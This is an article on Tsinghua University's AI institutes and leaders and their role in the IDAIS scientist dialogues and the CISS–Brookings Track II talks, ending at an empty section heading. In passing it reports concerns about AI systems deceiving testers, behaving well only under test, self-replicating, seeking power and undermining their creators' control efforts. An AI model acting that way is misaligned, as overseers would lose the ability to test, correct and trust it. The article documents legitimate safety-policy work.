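# Tsinghua University in international dialogue on AI safety

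## The institutes and the people who lead them

People from Tsinghua University, a public research university in Beijing, often help organise meetings where Chinese and foreign experts discuss the dangers of advanced AI. Four of them appear especially often: the computer scientist Andrew Yao, the former technology executive Ya-Qin Zhang, the policy scholar Xue Lan and the former diplomat Fu Ying. (Xue and Fu are family names, which come first in Chinese.) Each founded or leads an institute at Tsinghua. Yao and Zhang built institutes for technical research, while Xue's institute works on policy and Fu's centre works on security and foreign affairs.

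### Some terms

Most of these talks are Track II, meaning regular talks between experts and former officials who do not speak for their governments. Participants can try out ideas that no government has approved, but they cannot commit a government to anything. Talks between serving officials are called Track I. China and the United States have used both for AI. Fu's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, have held Track II talks on AI and international security since October 2019, and CISS said in 2026 that there had been 14 rounds. The two governments were also reportedly planning official talks on AI safety for mid-September 2026, according to Pekingnology (2026), a newsletter on Chinese affairs. These would be the first official talks devoted to the subject since Donald Trump returned to the presidency.

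Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Much of the worry about them concerns loss of control, when people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. Xue discussed this risk in July 2026 in an interview with the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper. Pekingnology carried the interview in English. He sorted the risks of AI into misuse, loss of control and effects on society as a whole, and called loss of control the most concerning. His example was an AI that keeps improving itself with no human engineer involved, so that nobody could know how capable it would become.

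Several governments have created AI safety institutes, state-backed bodies that study or test the risks of advanced AI and deal with similar bodies abroad. Britain and the United States announced theirs in 2023. China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), dates from 2025.

The word "safety" in these names causes trouble in translation because Chinese has a single word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of scientists' meetings, published a 2024 statement that uses "AI safety" in English and *anquan* in Chinese. The Chinese name of Fu's centre also uses *anquan*, but its English name uses "Security". English speakers usually distinguish the two. A safety problem is a system doing harm its makers did not intend, while a security problem involves an enemy, a criminal or a threat to the state.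 A Chinese official who speaks of AI *anquan* may mean either or both, and only the context can settle it. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, English readers saw a change of emphasis that is hard to reproduce in Chinese.

### Yao's institute and the College of AI

Yao has been at Tsinghua longer than the other scientists relevant here. He was born in Shanghai and grew up in Taiwan, where he studied physics at National Taiwan University. He then earned doctorates in physics at Harvard and in computer science at the University of Illinois. According to his biography at the Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences (IIIS), which he founded, he went on to teach at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Princeton. He won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, in 2000 and left Princeton for Tsinghua in 2004.

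His field is the theory of computation, the mathematical study of what computers can do and what resources they need to do it. He did not become known for work on the neural networks behind today's AI. His influence in debates about AI probably comes more from his scientific reputation and the students he has trained in China than from any work of his own on current models.

In 2005 Yao launched an undergraduate programme, the Yao Class, which became one of the most selective in the country, and in 2011 Tsinghua set up IIIS around his work. The institute's research covers computer science, quantum information and AI, with links to economics, manufacturing, healthcare and finance. According to IIIS, by January 2024 it had produced more than 600 bachelor's graduates and 167 PhDs, and more than 60 alumni were teaching at leading universities, including some abroad. The institute also works with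 companies, with the stated aim of supporting "national strategic industries".

In April 2024 Tsinghua added a College of AI, also headed by Yao. South China Morning Post's profile page, *Andrew Yao*, lists him as dean of both. The college aims to make breakthroughs in the foundations of AI, its underlying architecture and future models of computing, and to train researchers. Some of its people work on safety. The college's *Wechat official account* page lists among its achievements a paper on making large models safer, which its researchers presented at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, a leading conference in the field. The page also lists a paper on a model small enough to run on personal devices, a kind of work closer to the college's main focus.

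Yao is also dean of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, a research institute that helped host the scientists' 2025 meeting.

### Zhang's institute for AI in industry

Zhang came to Tsinghua from business. He studied electronic engineering at the University of Science and Technology of China and received his doctorate from George Washington University in 1989. According to a dated curriculum vitae, Tsinghua University's *张亚勤*, he next worked at the laboratories of the American telephone company GTE and then at the Sarnoff Corporation in Princeton, where he directed a multimedia laboratory. He joined Microsoft in 1999 and spent about 16 years there, during which he ran Microsoft Research Asia, the company's Beijing laboratory, and chaired Microsoft China. From 2014 to 2019 he was president of Baidu, the Chinese search company that also develops AI models and self-driving cars.

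Zhang still has ties to industry. Tsinghua AIR's *Ya-Qin Zhang* lists him as a board member of four public companies and chair of the alliance of firms around Apollo, an open platform for autonomous driving. He also sits on an industry board of the United Nations Development Programme. He therefore comes to meetings with foreign scientists knowing from the inside how AI companies work, and with a continuing interest in how they fare.

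Tsinghua opened the Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR) in December 2020 with Zhang as its dean. Zhang named transport, healthcare and the Internet of Things as the fields where the institute would apply AI, according to *Tsinghua University establishes institute for AI industry research* (2020), a report from the state news agency Xinhua published by China Daily. Tsinghua AIR's *About AIR* says the institute's mission is to "fuel the industrial upgrade", with the university and companies both driving it.

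According to its newsletter on the second half of 2025, Tsinghua AIR runs a joint centre on large AI models with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and another on 6G networks and intelligent computing with the telecom software firm AsiaInfo. Its researchers won a track of an international robotics contest with a model for controlling robot arms, and they discussed drug discovery with AstraZeneca. They have also built Agent Hospital, a simulation in which AI doctors treat AI patients from the first symptoms to the follow-up visit. In the short profiles on the institute's *Research Team* page, the closest match to AI safety is one researcher's interest in "reliable artificial intelligence".

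AIR's place in the safety dialogues comes mostly from Zhang. He was one of the four conveners of the first IDAIS meeting in 2023. In July 2025 he took part in a session on governing advanced AI at a United Nations summit. That month he also joined a round table in Shanghai, by video link, on where scientists agree and disagree about superintelligence.

Zhang no longer runs AIR, although IDAIS and other organisations still list him as its dean. His titles are now founding dean and chair professor. Tsinghua AIR's *Yang Liu* lists Liu as dean since 2025. Liu specialises in language processing and medical AI and had been executive dean for the previous five years.

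### Xue's institute for AI governance

The Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) does policy work. Tsinghua approved it in April 2020, eight months before AIR opened, and Xue is its dean. According to its *Overview*, I-AIIG studies the theory of global AI governance and the practical needs of policy, and one of its aims is "to provide intellectual support for China's active engagement" in the field. The job of its academic staff includes helping China gain a larger role.

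I-AIIG's partners include Cambridge University, Carnegie Mellon University, the Technical University of Munich and the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications technology. Its main event is the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum, which met at the University of Melbourne in November 2025. It also publishes reports on AI governance, runs contests in which young people apply AI to the UN's development goals, and takes part in a research hub that Tsinghua opened with the United Nations University.

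Much of this concerns access to AI and its uses rather than catastrophe. Liang Zheng, one of the institute's vice deans, has described AI in China as "an enabler to improve existing industry". Yet the institute's home page also features interviews in which the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell warns of human extinction. I-AIIG has people who focus mainly on each of these concerns.

Xue's career combines American training with Chinese advisory work. He earned a doctorate in engineering and public policy at Carnegie Mellon in 1991 and taught as an assistant professor at George Washington University. In 1996, according to Schwarzman College's *薛 澜*, he returned to China to teach at Tsinghua. He helped lead its School of Public Policy and Management from 2000 to 2018, finally as dean. He is now also dean of Schwarzman College, which offers a master's programme to students from around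 the world. Fudan University's *Xue Lan* (2026), a profile from July, confirms both current deanships.

Two of his many other posts relate directly to AI. The University of Hong Kong's page for a 2026 conference, *Professor Lan Xue*, lists him as a counsellor of the State Council, China's cabinet, and as chair of the National Expert Committee on Next Generation AI Governance. Fu writes in *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility* that the Ministry of Science and Technology set up the committee in February 2019, and lists the eight principles the committee issued for AI. These include "safety and controllability" and "agile governance", the idea that rules should change as the technology does.

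These advisory posts let Xue put his views to the government but do not make him a minister or a negotiator, and he can still attend Track II meetings as a scholar. He has also kept his American connections, as an adjunct professor at Carnegie Mellon and a non-resident senior fellow at Brookings, the think tank that holds talks with Fu's centre.

### Fu's centre for security and strategy

CISS is the second-oldest of these bodies, after IIIS. Tsinghua established it on 7 November 2018 as a think tank on international security. CISS's *External Security Risks for China 2026* (2026) lists policy suggestions for decision-makers among its objectives. CISS studies AI alongside relations with the United States, regional security and trade. It has a programme on AI and international security but does no technical research.

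Much of CISS's work is unofficial diplomacy. The entries in its *Events* for autumn 2026 are mostly about visits by delegations from South Korea, Singapore, Germany, the European Union and the United States. Several of these delegations discussed AI as well as the state of US–China relations. In late September, during the UN General Assembly, members of the AI programme travelled to New York, where they held a Track II session with Brookings and visited think tanks and international organisations.

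Fu spent more than three decades in the foreign service before she founded the centre. She joined the Ministry of Foreign Affairs in 1978. After working with the UN peacekeeping mission in Cambodia and serving in Indonesia, she became ambassador to the Philippines in 1998, to Australia in 2004 and to the United Kingdom in 2007. She was a vice minister from 2009 to 2013. According to the Paris Peace Forum's *Fu Ying*, from 2013 to 2018 she chaired the foreign affairs committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, and was the congress's spokesperson. She was then the committee's vice-chair until 2023.

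Fu has been interested in AI since at least 2019. That November, she recalls, she joined former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt in a discussion of AI at a forum in Beijing. Kissinger argued that technologists and policy experts had to work through the subject together. Fu asked whether China and the United States could cooperate on the technology or would use it to weaken each other.

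She no longer holds public office, but her essay stays close to the official line. She credits Xi Jinping's thinking on diplomacy for China's approach to AI governance and blames Washington for the lack of cooperation between the two governments. Her counterparts can reasonably treat what she says as a guide to Beijing's views rather than as independent criticism.

Fu Ying's current role at CISS is a little unclear. CISS's *FU Ying* calls her founding chairperson, and an October 2026 news item from the centre, about a Chinese delegation she led to an Arctic conference in Iceland, calls her its director. The staff list, which is the better guide to who runs the centre, names Da Wei as director and does not include Fu. She seems to have kept a public role without the daily management. Da is a professor of international relations who, according to Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Da Wei*,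 worked for over two decades at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a large state think tank in Beijing.

### Overlapping posts

The institutes have separate staffs and do very different work, but their leaders sit on one another's committees. Yao chairs I-AIIG's academic committee, and I-AIIG's *Academic Committee* lists Zhang and Russell as members. Xue sits on CISS's academic committee, according to CISS's *XUE Lan*. The table lists the posts of the people most important to the dialogues.

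| | IIIS and College of AI | AIR | I-AIIG | CISS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Dean of both | – | Chair of academic committee | – |
| Ya-Qin Zhang | – | Founding dean, chair professor | Academic committee | – |
| Xue Lan | – | – | Dean | Academic committee |
| Fu Ying | – | – | – | Founding chair |
| Xiao Qian | – | – | Vice dean | Deputy director |
| Stuart Russell | – | – | Academic committee | – |

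Everyone in the table with posts at more than one institute has a post at Xue's institute, I-AIIG. Yao and Zhang have no seat at CISS, and Fu has none at the technical institutes, so I-AIIG is where the scientists and the foreign policy people meet. Three members of I-AIIG's committee, Yao, Zhang and Russell, also convened the first IDAIS meeting, together with the Canadian AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, who is not on the committee.

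Xiao Qian helps to run both I-AIIG and CISS, which is stronger evidence of people working together than committee seats, which can be honorary. Like Fu, she began as a diplomat. According to CISS's *XIAO Qian*, she worked in the foreign ministry from 2003 to 2014, with postings to the embassies in Russia and the United Kingdom. In 2015 she moved to the foreign affairs committee of the National People's Congress, where her duties included working for the spokesperson's office. Fu was then the committee's chair and the spokesperson, so the two women very likely knew each other well before they were colleagues at Tsinghua.

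From 2015 Xiao also helped to build a strategy institute at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. According to I-AIIG's *XIAO Qian*, she organised a series of US–China expert meetings there. She joined Tsinghua in January 2019, two months after CISS opened, and helped to set up both CISS and I-AIIG. She has since attended the US–China talks on AI and security and helped to organise I-AIIG's annual forum.

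Xiao now heads the university's Office of International Affairs in addition to holding senior roles in the policy institute and the security centre. The university also keeps some control over CISS through the centre's management committee. CISS lists the committee's director as Xiang Botao, a deputy secretary of Tsinghua's Communist Party committee. The academic committee, to which Xue belongs, includes scholars from Peking University and Fudan University and an adviser from the China Association of Military Science.

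Outside the university, Yao and Xue are both among the leaders of CnAISDA, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI is an American research institute that warns of extinction from superhuman AI.

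## The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Yao and Zhang started IDAIS in October 2023 with Bengio and Russell. The group has met five times, and each time the participants signed a statement on how governments and AI companies should deal with the technology's worst risks. The early statements were mostly about systems that nobody had built yet, while the latest, from London in April 2026, is mostly about attacks that the signatories expected within a year.

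### Who runs the series and pays for it

FAR.AI, a California non-profit that works to make AI trustworthy, organised the first meeting. Its partners were the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which Russell founded at Berkeley, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British body that brings people together for frank discussion across political divides. According to FAR.AI's *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023), the purpose was to build a shared understanding of the risks, inform talks between governments and prepare for cooperation against the worst outcomes, including human extinction.

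The Safe AI Forum now runs the series. Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk founded the organisation in 2023 as a project inside FAR.AI. By May 2025 it had become an independent non-profit, according to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025), though FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, joined its board in a personal capacity.

Little information about the funding is public. FAR.AI's page on the *International Dialogues on AI Safety* says the Safe AI Forum takes no money from corporate AI labs, but it does not name the donors. People from AI companies can still take part, and signatories have included the founder of Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance, both Chinese companies, and a researcher at the American company Anthropic.

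Heide has also written about how to run such meetings. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, October 2023) called them a promising way to reduce large-scale risks from AI. The three writers' advice to organisers drew on comparable past events, research into Track II diplomacy and their own experience.

### How the scientists write a statement

Each meeting lasts two to four days. The scientists usually settle on a text first and then present it to officials and other leaders. In Beijing they spent the first day discussing safety research and possible regulation, and finished with a statement. The next day they took it to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.AI, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. In Venice they based the text on the first day's discussions, and policymakers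 and the former Irish president Mary Robinson joined them on the second day.

Governments therefore have no veto over the wording. The scientists can ask for more than any government has agreed to, but no government has a stake in the result. IDAIS publishes the final texts in English and Chinese with the names of the signatories. It does not publish a record of disagreements alongside them, so outsiders cannot tell what the participants gave up to get 20 or 30 people to sign.

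### Ditchley Park, October 2023

The first meeting took place at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit. It focused on how governments could keep frontier AI from escaping human control or helping people do great harm. The 19 signatories wrote that AI might threaten humanity's existence in the coming decades. They also saw a nearer danger, because users could easily bypass the safety filters of the time.

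CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) includes the full text. Many of the demands were meant to let governments know what developers were building. Anyone who created, sold or used a model above a certain level of capability would have to register it, even if it was an open-source copy. Governments would monitor large data centres and track AI incidents, and independent auditors would examine the developers of frontier models.

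The signatories also asked for red lines, meaning capabilities or behaviours that no AI system should have or show. If a system crossed one, its operators would have to shut it down immediately, along with every copy. They did not yet propose where the lines should be. They said leading developers should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

Yao and Zhang were the only signatories from Tsinghua. Their public comments were milder than the text they signed. Zhang urged governments and companies to invest heavily in safety research, and Yao spoke of working together "as a global community". Russell said that if developers could not show that their systems were safe, "they cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop."

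The Chinese version is stricter than the English on one point. Under the English text, developers of the most advanced models should demonstrate "to regulators' satisfaction" that their systems will not cross the red lines. Under the Chinese text, they must prove this to obtain the regulators' approval, which sounds more like a licensing requirement.

### Beijing, March 2024

The second meeting, on 10 and 11 March 2024, was about where the red lines should be. The participants agreed on five, which are listed in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) and paraphrased in the table. They described the list as incomplete and said they would build on it.

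| Red line | What the signatories would forbid |
|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | A system able to copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and help. Creating a new system of similar or greater ability also counts. |
| Power seeking | A system taking actions that unduly increase its own power and influence |
| Weapons | A system substantially helping anyone to design weapons of mass destruction, or violating the biological or chemical weapons conventions |
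| Cyberattacks | A system able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm |
| Deception | A system able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross one of the other lines |

The lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception apply to what a system can do, even if it never does it. A model that could carry out a damaging cyberattack but always refused would still violate the rule. This is strict, but it lets developers test for violations before release. Power seeking is harder to test for because the line depends on what a system does, and someone has to decide when an increase in power is "undue".

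Enforcing the other four red lines depends on the ban on deception. Regulators can only enforce a red line if their tests work, and a good test result would be worthless if the system could reliably fool its testers.

For enforcement, the signatories again asked for registration, this time of large training runs as well as models. Each country would write its own rules to a common standard, and an international audit would check them. A country whose rules did not meet the standard would lose access to global markets. Developers would have to show convincingly that their systems would not cross the lines, for example through rigorous tests or mathematical proofs. The market rule is the closest thing to a sanction in the early statements, and it is probably the hardest part to achieve, because the United States and China would both have to let outsiders judge their laws.

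The organisers reported that Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the statement, but did not name the officials or report any promise from them. Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher who took part, described "remarkable agreement" on the red lines, according to Silicon UK.

Fu, Xue, Yao and Zhang all signed in Beijing, so the heads of all four Tsinghua institutes had now signed an IDAIS statement. The Chinese signatories also included the people from Zhipu AI and ByteDance. No one from a leading American AI company signed a statement until Sam Bowman of Anthropic did so in Venice.

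### Venice, September 2024

The participants met in Venice from 5 to 8 September 2024 to discuss which institutions could make the red lines effective. The Berggruen Institute, an American think tank, hosted the meeting. The participants called AI safety a global public good, an economics term for something that benefits every country, including those that haven't paid for it. They also asked states to treat safety as an area for cooperation, separate from their competition over AI capabilities.

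The first proposal in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) was an international body to bring together national AI safety authorities. Its members would register models, report incidents and prepare plans for emergencies. They would also agree on tripwires, or warning signs that set off a response.

The second proposal was a set of checks that would grow stricter as models became more capable. States would set early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model might be close to a red line. Models below the threshold would need only limited testing, while developers of models above it would have to submit a safety case, which the signatories defined as a quantitative analysis that would convince scientists that the design was safe. They wanted this analysis because tests can reveal a danger but give only a rough understanding of a model. States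 could also require independent experts to approve the safety case before the developer trained the model further or released it.

The third was an international research programme on verification, which would give states ways to check the safety claims of developers and, eventually, of other states. The methods might include outside audits, software records and mechanisms built into AI chips, and they would have to protect secrets. Verification matters most for the United States and China, since neither is likely to accept limits on its AI unless it can check that the other is keeping to them.

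Two versions of the statement differ on how much funding this research should receive. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, an article by Berggruen Institute co-founder Gardels, gives the target as a third of AI research and development. The text on record as the IDAIS statement has only "a significant fraction". One version is presumably a draft, in which case the signatories may have softened a figure they had included in both earlier statements.

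Futurism complained that the Venice statement was "relatively vague" about what the risks were and how they might arise. The criticism is partly fair. The signatories referred to the Beijing red lines for the specific dangers, but neither text explains how a system would come to cross one.

Yao, Xue and Fu signed again, and two more people from Tsinghua joined them: He Tianxing of IIIS and Tang Jie, a computer science professor who was also Zhipu AI's chief scientist. Tsinghua AIR's *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024) confirms that Zhang attended, but whether he signed is less clear. His name is missing from IDAIS's published list for Venice, but FAR.AI's page marks him as a signatory.

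### Shanghai, July 2025

The fourth meeting, from 22 to 25 July 2025, was about deception by AI systems. The local hosts were Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The meeting ended the day before the World AI Conference (WAIC), China's main AI event, opened in the same city.

The participants wrote that some existing systems already showed "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts", and described several cases. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) noted that this was new, because earlier statements had treated such risks as largely in the future. Concordia AI is an AI safety organisation whose chief executive, Brian Tse, took part in the meeting and signed the statement.

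Deception is a serious problem for the earlier proposals, which relied heavily on testing. If a model behaves well only when it is likely to be under test, its developer may release it believing that it is safe. The signatories asked for three things:

- Developers should have to evaluate their advanced models rigorously, let people try to break them, and monitor them before and after release.
- Countries should agree on red lines for AI behaviour that others can verify, with an international body to coordinate standards.
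- Researchers should develop systems that are "safe by design", so that developers do not have to add safety afterwards.

Concordia AI observed that much of the Shanghai statement repeated earlier ones. It combined red lines and verification methods that had appeared separately in the Beijing and Venice statements.

The scientists again took their text to senior Chinese officials and technology executives. On 24 July, during the dialogue, Hinton and Yao also met Chen Jining, the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai and a member of the Politburo. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025) says that Chen called AI a strategic priority for the city's development and spoke of building a framework to govern it. According to Concordia AI, the official account does not specify which risks they discussed. Scientists rarely meet a Politburo member, but it is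 hard to know what came of this meeting.

Six people from Tsinghua signed in Shanghai, out of 32 signatories. The table covers the first four meetings.

| | Ditchley Park 2023 | Beijing 2024 | Venice 2024 | Shanghai 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Ya-Qin Zhang | Signed | Signed | Lists differ | Signed |
| Xue Lan | – | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Fu Ying | – | Signed | Signed | Signed |
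| He Tianxing | – | – | Signed | Signed |
| Tang Jie | – | – | Signed | – |
| Xu Wei | – | – | – | Signed |

Xu and He both work at IIIS, where Xu is vice dean, and do research at the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. Yao leads both institutes, so he very likely brought them in. Zhang is the only signatory from AIR.

### London, April 2026

In March 2026, a month before the next meeting, Heide led a delegation from the Safe AI Forum to Tsinghua's College of AI. They held a joint seminar on AI safety with Yao and other experts at the college, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The brief report mentions no results. The visit put the organisers in touch with the college's own researchers, as well as the well-known figures who travel to the dialogues.

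The fifth meeting took place at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April, with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative as co-host. Yao and Zhang signed the statement, which appears in full in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

Its subject is misuse by non-state actors, such as criminal groups or lone individuals. The signatories argued that AI lets less skilled people cause harm and raises the amount of harm anyone can cause. Loss of control comes up only at the end, as one of the future risks.

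The signatories predicted that non-state actors "with minimal capacity" would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They were referring to attacks that could shut down hospitals, water supplies, power grids, financial markets or air traffic control. They wrote that frontier systems could already do in hours coding work that takes expert teams weeks, and could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. They thought some damage was now likely, but that quick action could still prevent society-wide harm.

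The forecast covers the year to April 2027. Even then it will be difficult to score, because the signatories did not define "certain state-level cyberattack capabilities", and a group may have a capability for some time before anyone sees it used. Western security officials were worried about the same trend. In June the heads of the cyber agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand wrote in NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) that AI was making attacks faster, larger and more sophisticated.

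The signatories had said in Beijing that no system should be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, and the systems they described in the London forecast were at least close to crossing that red line. Yet the London statement does not use the phrase "red line", and nobody demanded that developers shut those systems down. One possible reason is that a person still had to direct the attacks, so the systems were not acting on their own. The signatories may also have seen little chance of getting a shutdown and chosen demands that governments might accept.

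### Testing and delayed release

The signatories wanted governments and developers to agree on thresholds for dangerous cyber capabilities. A model that reached a threshold would have to be tested before release, and the developer might have to delay making it widely available. They asked for a "legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". A developer could then no longer drop the rule when a competitor was about to release a similar model.

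The proposal does not define "legal compact," which could mean a national law, a contract between a government and a company, or a treaty. It describes how the rule should work but gives no figures for the thresholds, leaving the hardest decisions to others.

The delay could be temporary, since its purpose is to give defenders time. The developer would first let trusted defenders, such as the people who protect important computer systems, use the model to find and repair weaknesses. It would release the model more widely later, and for the most dangerous models it would check users' identities and watch for misuse.

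Anthropic was already doing something like this. It had kept a model called Mythos from the public because of its hacking abilities, but had given access to 12 partners, mainly American technology companies and banks, and to more than 40 other organisations, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026). The London signatories did not address whether a Chinese bank or hospital should get early access to an American model, or the reverse. This will matter if the two countries are to treat the threat as shared, because the same software flaws can affect both, and a defender without access may be the last to learn of them.

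They made similar proposals for biology, where they expected the danger to come a little later. They wrote that in two years frontier systems had gone from well below PhD-level experts to above them on tasks such as planning experiments and solving laboratory problems. They proposed tiered oversight modelled on laboratory biosafety levels, with public authorities getting early access to the most worrying models. Companies that make DNA to order would have to screen orders for dangerous sequences.

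The statement ends with an argument aimed at people who want AI to succeed. The Chernobyl accident still harms civilian nuclear power, and the signatories warned that an AI disaster could destroy public trust in the same way. The English original puts the stakes at "trillions of dollars and millions of lives", while the official Chinese translation has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. The discrepancy is large for a text meant for two governments, but it looks like a translation error.

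### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers the model learned in training, so anyone can download, run and change the model. The developer cannot take it back or see who uses it and for what. Users can retrain it to stop it from refusing requests. The London signatories therefore thought that delaying release was especially important for frontier open-weight models.

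The signatories proposed removing dangerous biological knowledge from training data. A model never trained on this material should be harder to weaponize than one trained on it and then trained to refuse. They called this one of the few safeguards available for open-weight models. They did not think it would be enough in the long run, but it might slow the spread of dangerous capabilities while researchers developed better safeguards.

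These passages matter because Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models, while the leading American companies mostly keep their best models closed. A legal delay would probably hurt Chinese companies more. DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in January 2025 shook financial markets and made people around the world take Chinese AI more seriously (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Openness is also part of China's diplomacy. In a speech in July 2026, three months after the London meeting, Xi Jinping called for countries to encourage open source and sharing (People's Daily, 2026). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) described Beijing as courting the rest of the world with open-source AI.

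Yao and Zhang were not rejecting that policy, since the statement doesn't call for a ban on open-weight models, and companies could keep publishing them if they filtered the training data. IDAIS signatories had supported restrictions on open models before, at Ditchley Park, where they wanted registration to cover open-source copies. The action plan released at WAIC in 2025 also included an "open source compliance system", according to Concordia AI. But a legally binding delay goes much further than promoting openness with some safety guidelines, and it would have been easier for two senior Chinese scientists to leave it out.

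### A special duty for the United States and China

The signatories said that "leading AI jurisdictions" had a particular responsibility to coordinate, and named the United States and China first. They called for each to build its own capacity to test frontier models for dangerous abilities, and for the two to share signs of AI-enabled attacks so that both could detect and stop misuse.

The focus on non-state attackers probably makes this easier to accept, because terrorists and criminals threaten both countries and neither government has to admit fault to say so. The statement does not limit governments' use of AI in their own hacking operations, which would be a much harder subject for Washington and Beijing. Official language in China was close to the scientists' on some points. In July 2026, WAIC's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) warned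 of threats to critical infrastructure and called for AI to be kept under human control.

### What the series has changed

The IDAIS statements are not binding. The signatories cannot commit their governments, and most cannot commit a company. IDAIS also does not publish a regular check on whether anyone has done what it asked. The statements from Ditchley Park and Beijing included a demand that developers spend a third of their research budgets on safety. The Venice statement changed this to "a significant fraction", and the London statement omits it, along with the call to register powerful models. The signatories may have decided that other measures were more urgent, but a reader cannot tell from the statements whether a demand has succeeded, failed or gone out of favour.

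Zhang answered the objection in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) by saying that many governments, "including China", had used the statements as a reference when they wrote policies and regulations. He gave no example of a rule that the statements had changed, though he may well know of cases that are not public. As a founder, he also has reason to think well of the results.

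Gardels, by contrast, compared IDAIS with the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from East and West discussed nuclear weapons from 1957. Those scientists could not bind their governments either, but Gardels credits them with influencing several arms control agreements, including the Partial Test Ban Treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On that view, it is too early to judge IDAIS, which began in 2023.

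The comparison has weaknesses. Governments controlled nuclear weapons, so scientists who persuaded governments had reached those in control, but private companies build most frontier AI. Gardels also puts his hope in "disinterested scientists", but some signatories have commercial interests. Zhang sits on company boards, and the founder of Zhipu AI signed in Beijing. Their presence may still make the statements more practical and give them a hearing in industry.

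The best evidence of influence is the ideas that Chinese institutions have adopted. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, whose researchers had signed the Venice statement, and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier AI risks, including cyberattacks, deception and self-replication. It combined red lines with early-warning indicators, much as the Venice signatories had proposed. The laboratory's researchers then used it to evaluate 18 models. But AI companies outside China had similar frameworks, so the researchers could have got the idea from them.

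The Venice signatories called AI safety a global public good. At WAIC the following year, China's premier, Li Qiang, said AI itself should be an international public good and linked this to helping poorer countries develop it. Despite the similar wording, Li's idea is mainly about access to AI rather than preventing harm, and a government could easily support it while doing little about safety.

In September 2026, American and Chinese officials agreed to continue talks on AI safety and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threatened national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). The two presidents met in Washington a few days later but reached no formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). The Venice signatories had asked for incident reporting two years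 earlier, but governments have used hotlines to manage nuclear risks since the Cold War, so the officials could have proposed the system without IDAIS's influence.

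## The Tsinghua and Brookings dialogue on AI and national security

The Track II talks between CISS and Brookings are less public than the work of the IDAIS scientists, who publish what they want governments to do. The talks deal with how the Chinese and American armed forces might use AI and how to stop a faulty system from starting a war. Some participants connect their work with a 2024 agreement between the two countries' presidents to keep nuclear weapons under human control.

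### How the talks began

In July 2019 CISS held a session about AI at the World Peace Forum, Tsinghua's annual security conference. Afterwards people from Brookings asked Fu Ying whether the two institutions could hold a US–China dialogue on AI and national security, and the first round took place that October. Xiao Qian gave this account at an online event in January 2025. The transcript, Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), is the fullest public account of the talks.

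Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue for Brookings, said the founders were worried about an arms race. AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, had recently beaten the world's best players of the board game Go, and people had begun to wonder what similar systems might do in more dangerous fields. If each country saw the other building up its military AI without knowing why, the two could end up in a war that neither wanted. Meserole also thought it made sense to begin with only two countries because, in his account, rules on nuclear weapons took shape between the superpowers first and then spread.

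Two private funders, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, have paid for the meetings, according to Brookings' early 2024 article *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. The Berggruen Institute later hosted the IDAIS scientists in Venice, and the Minderoo Foundation is the charity of the Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest. Private funding makes it easier for both governments to keep their distance from the talks, but it also leaves the talks dependent on a few donors staying interested.

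### Security experts rather than AI scientists

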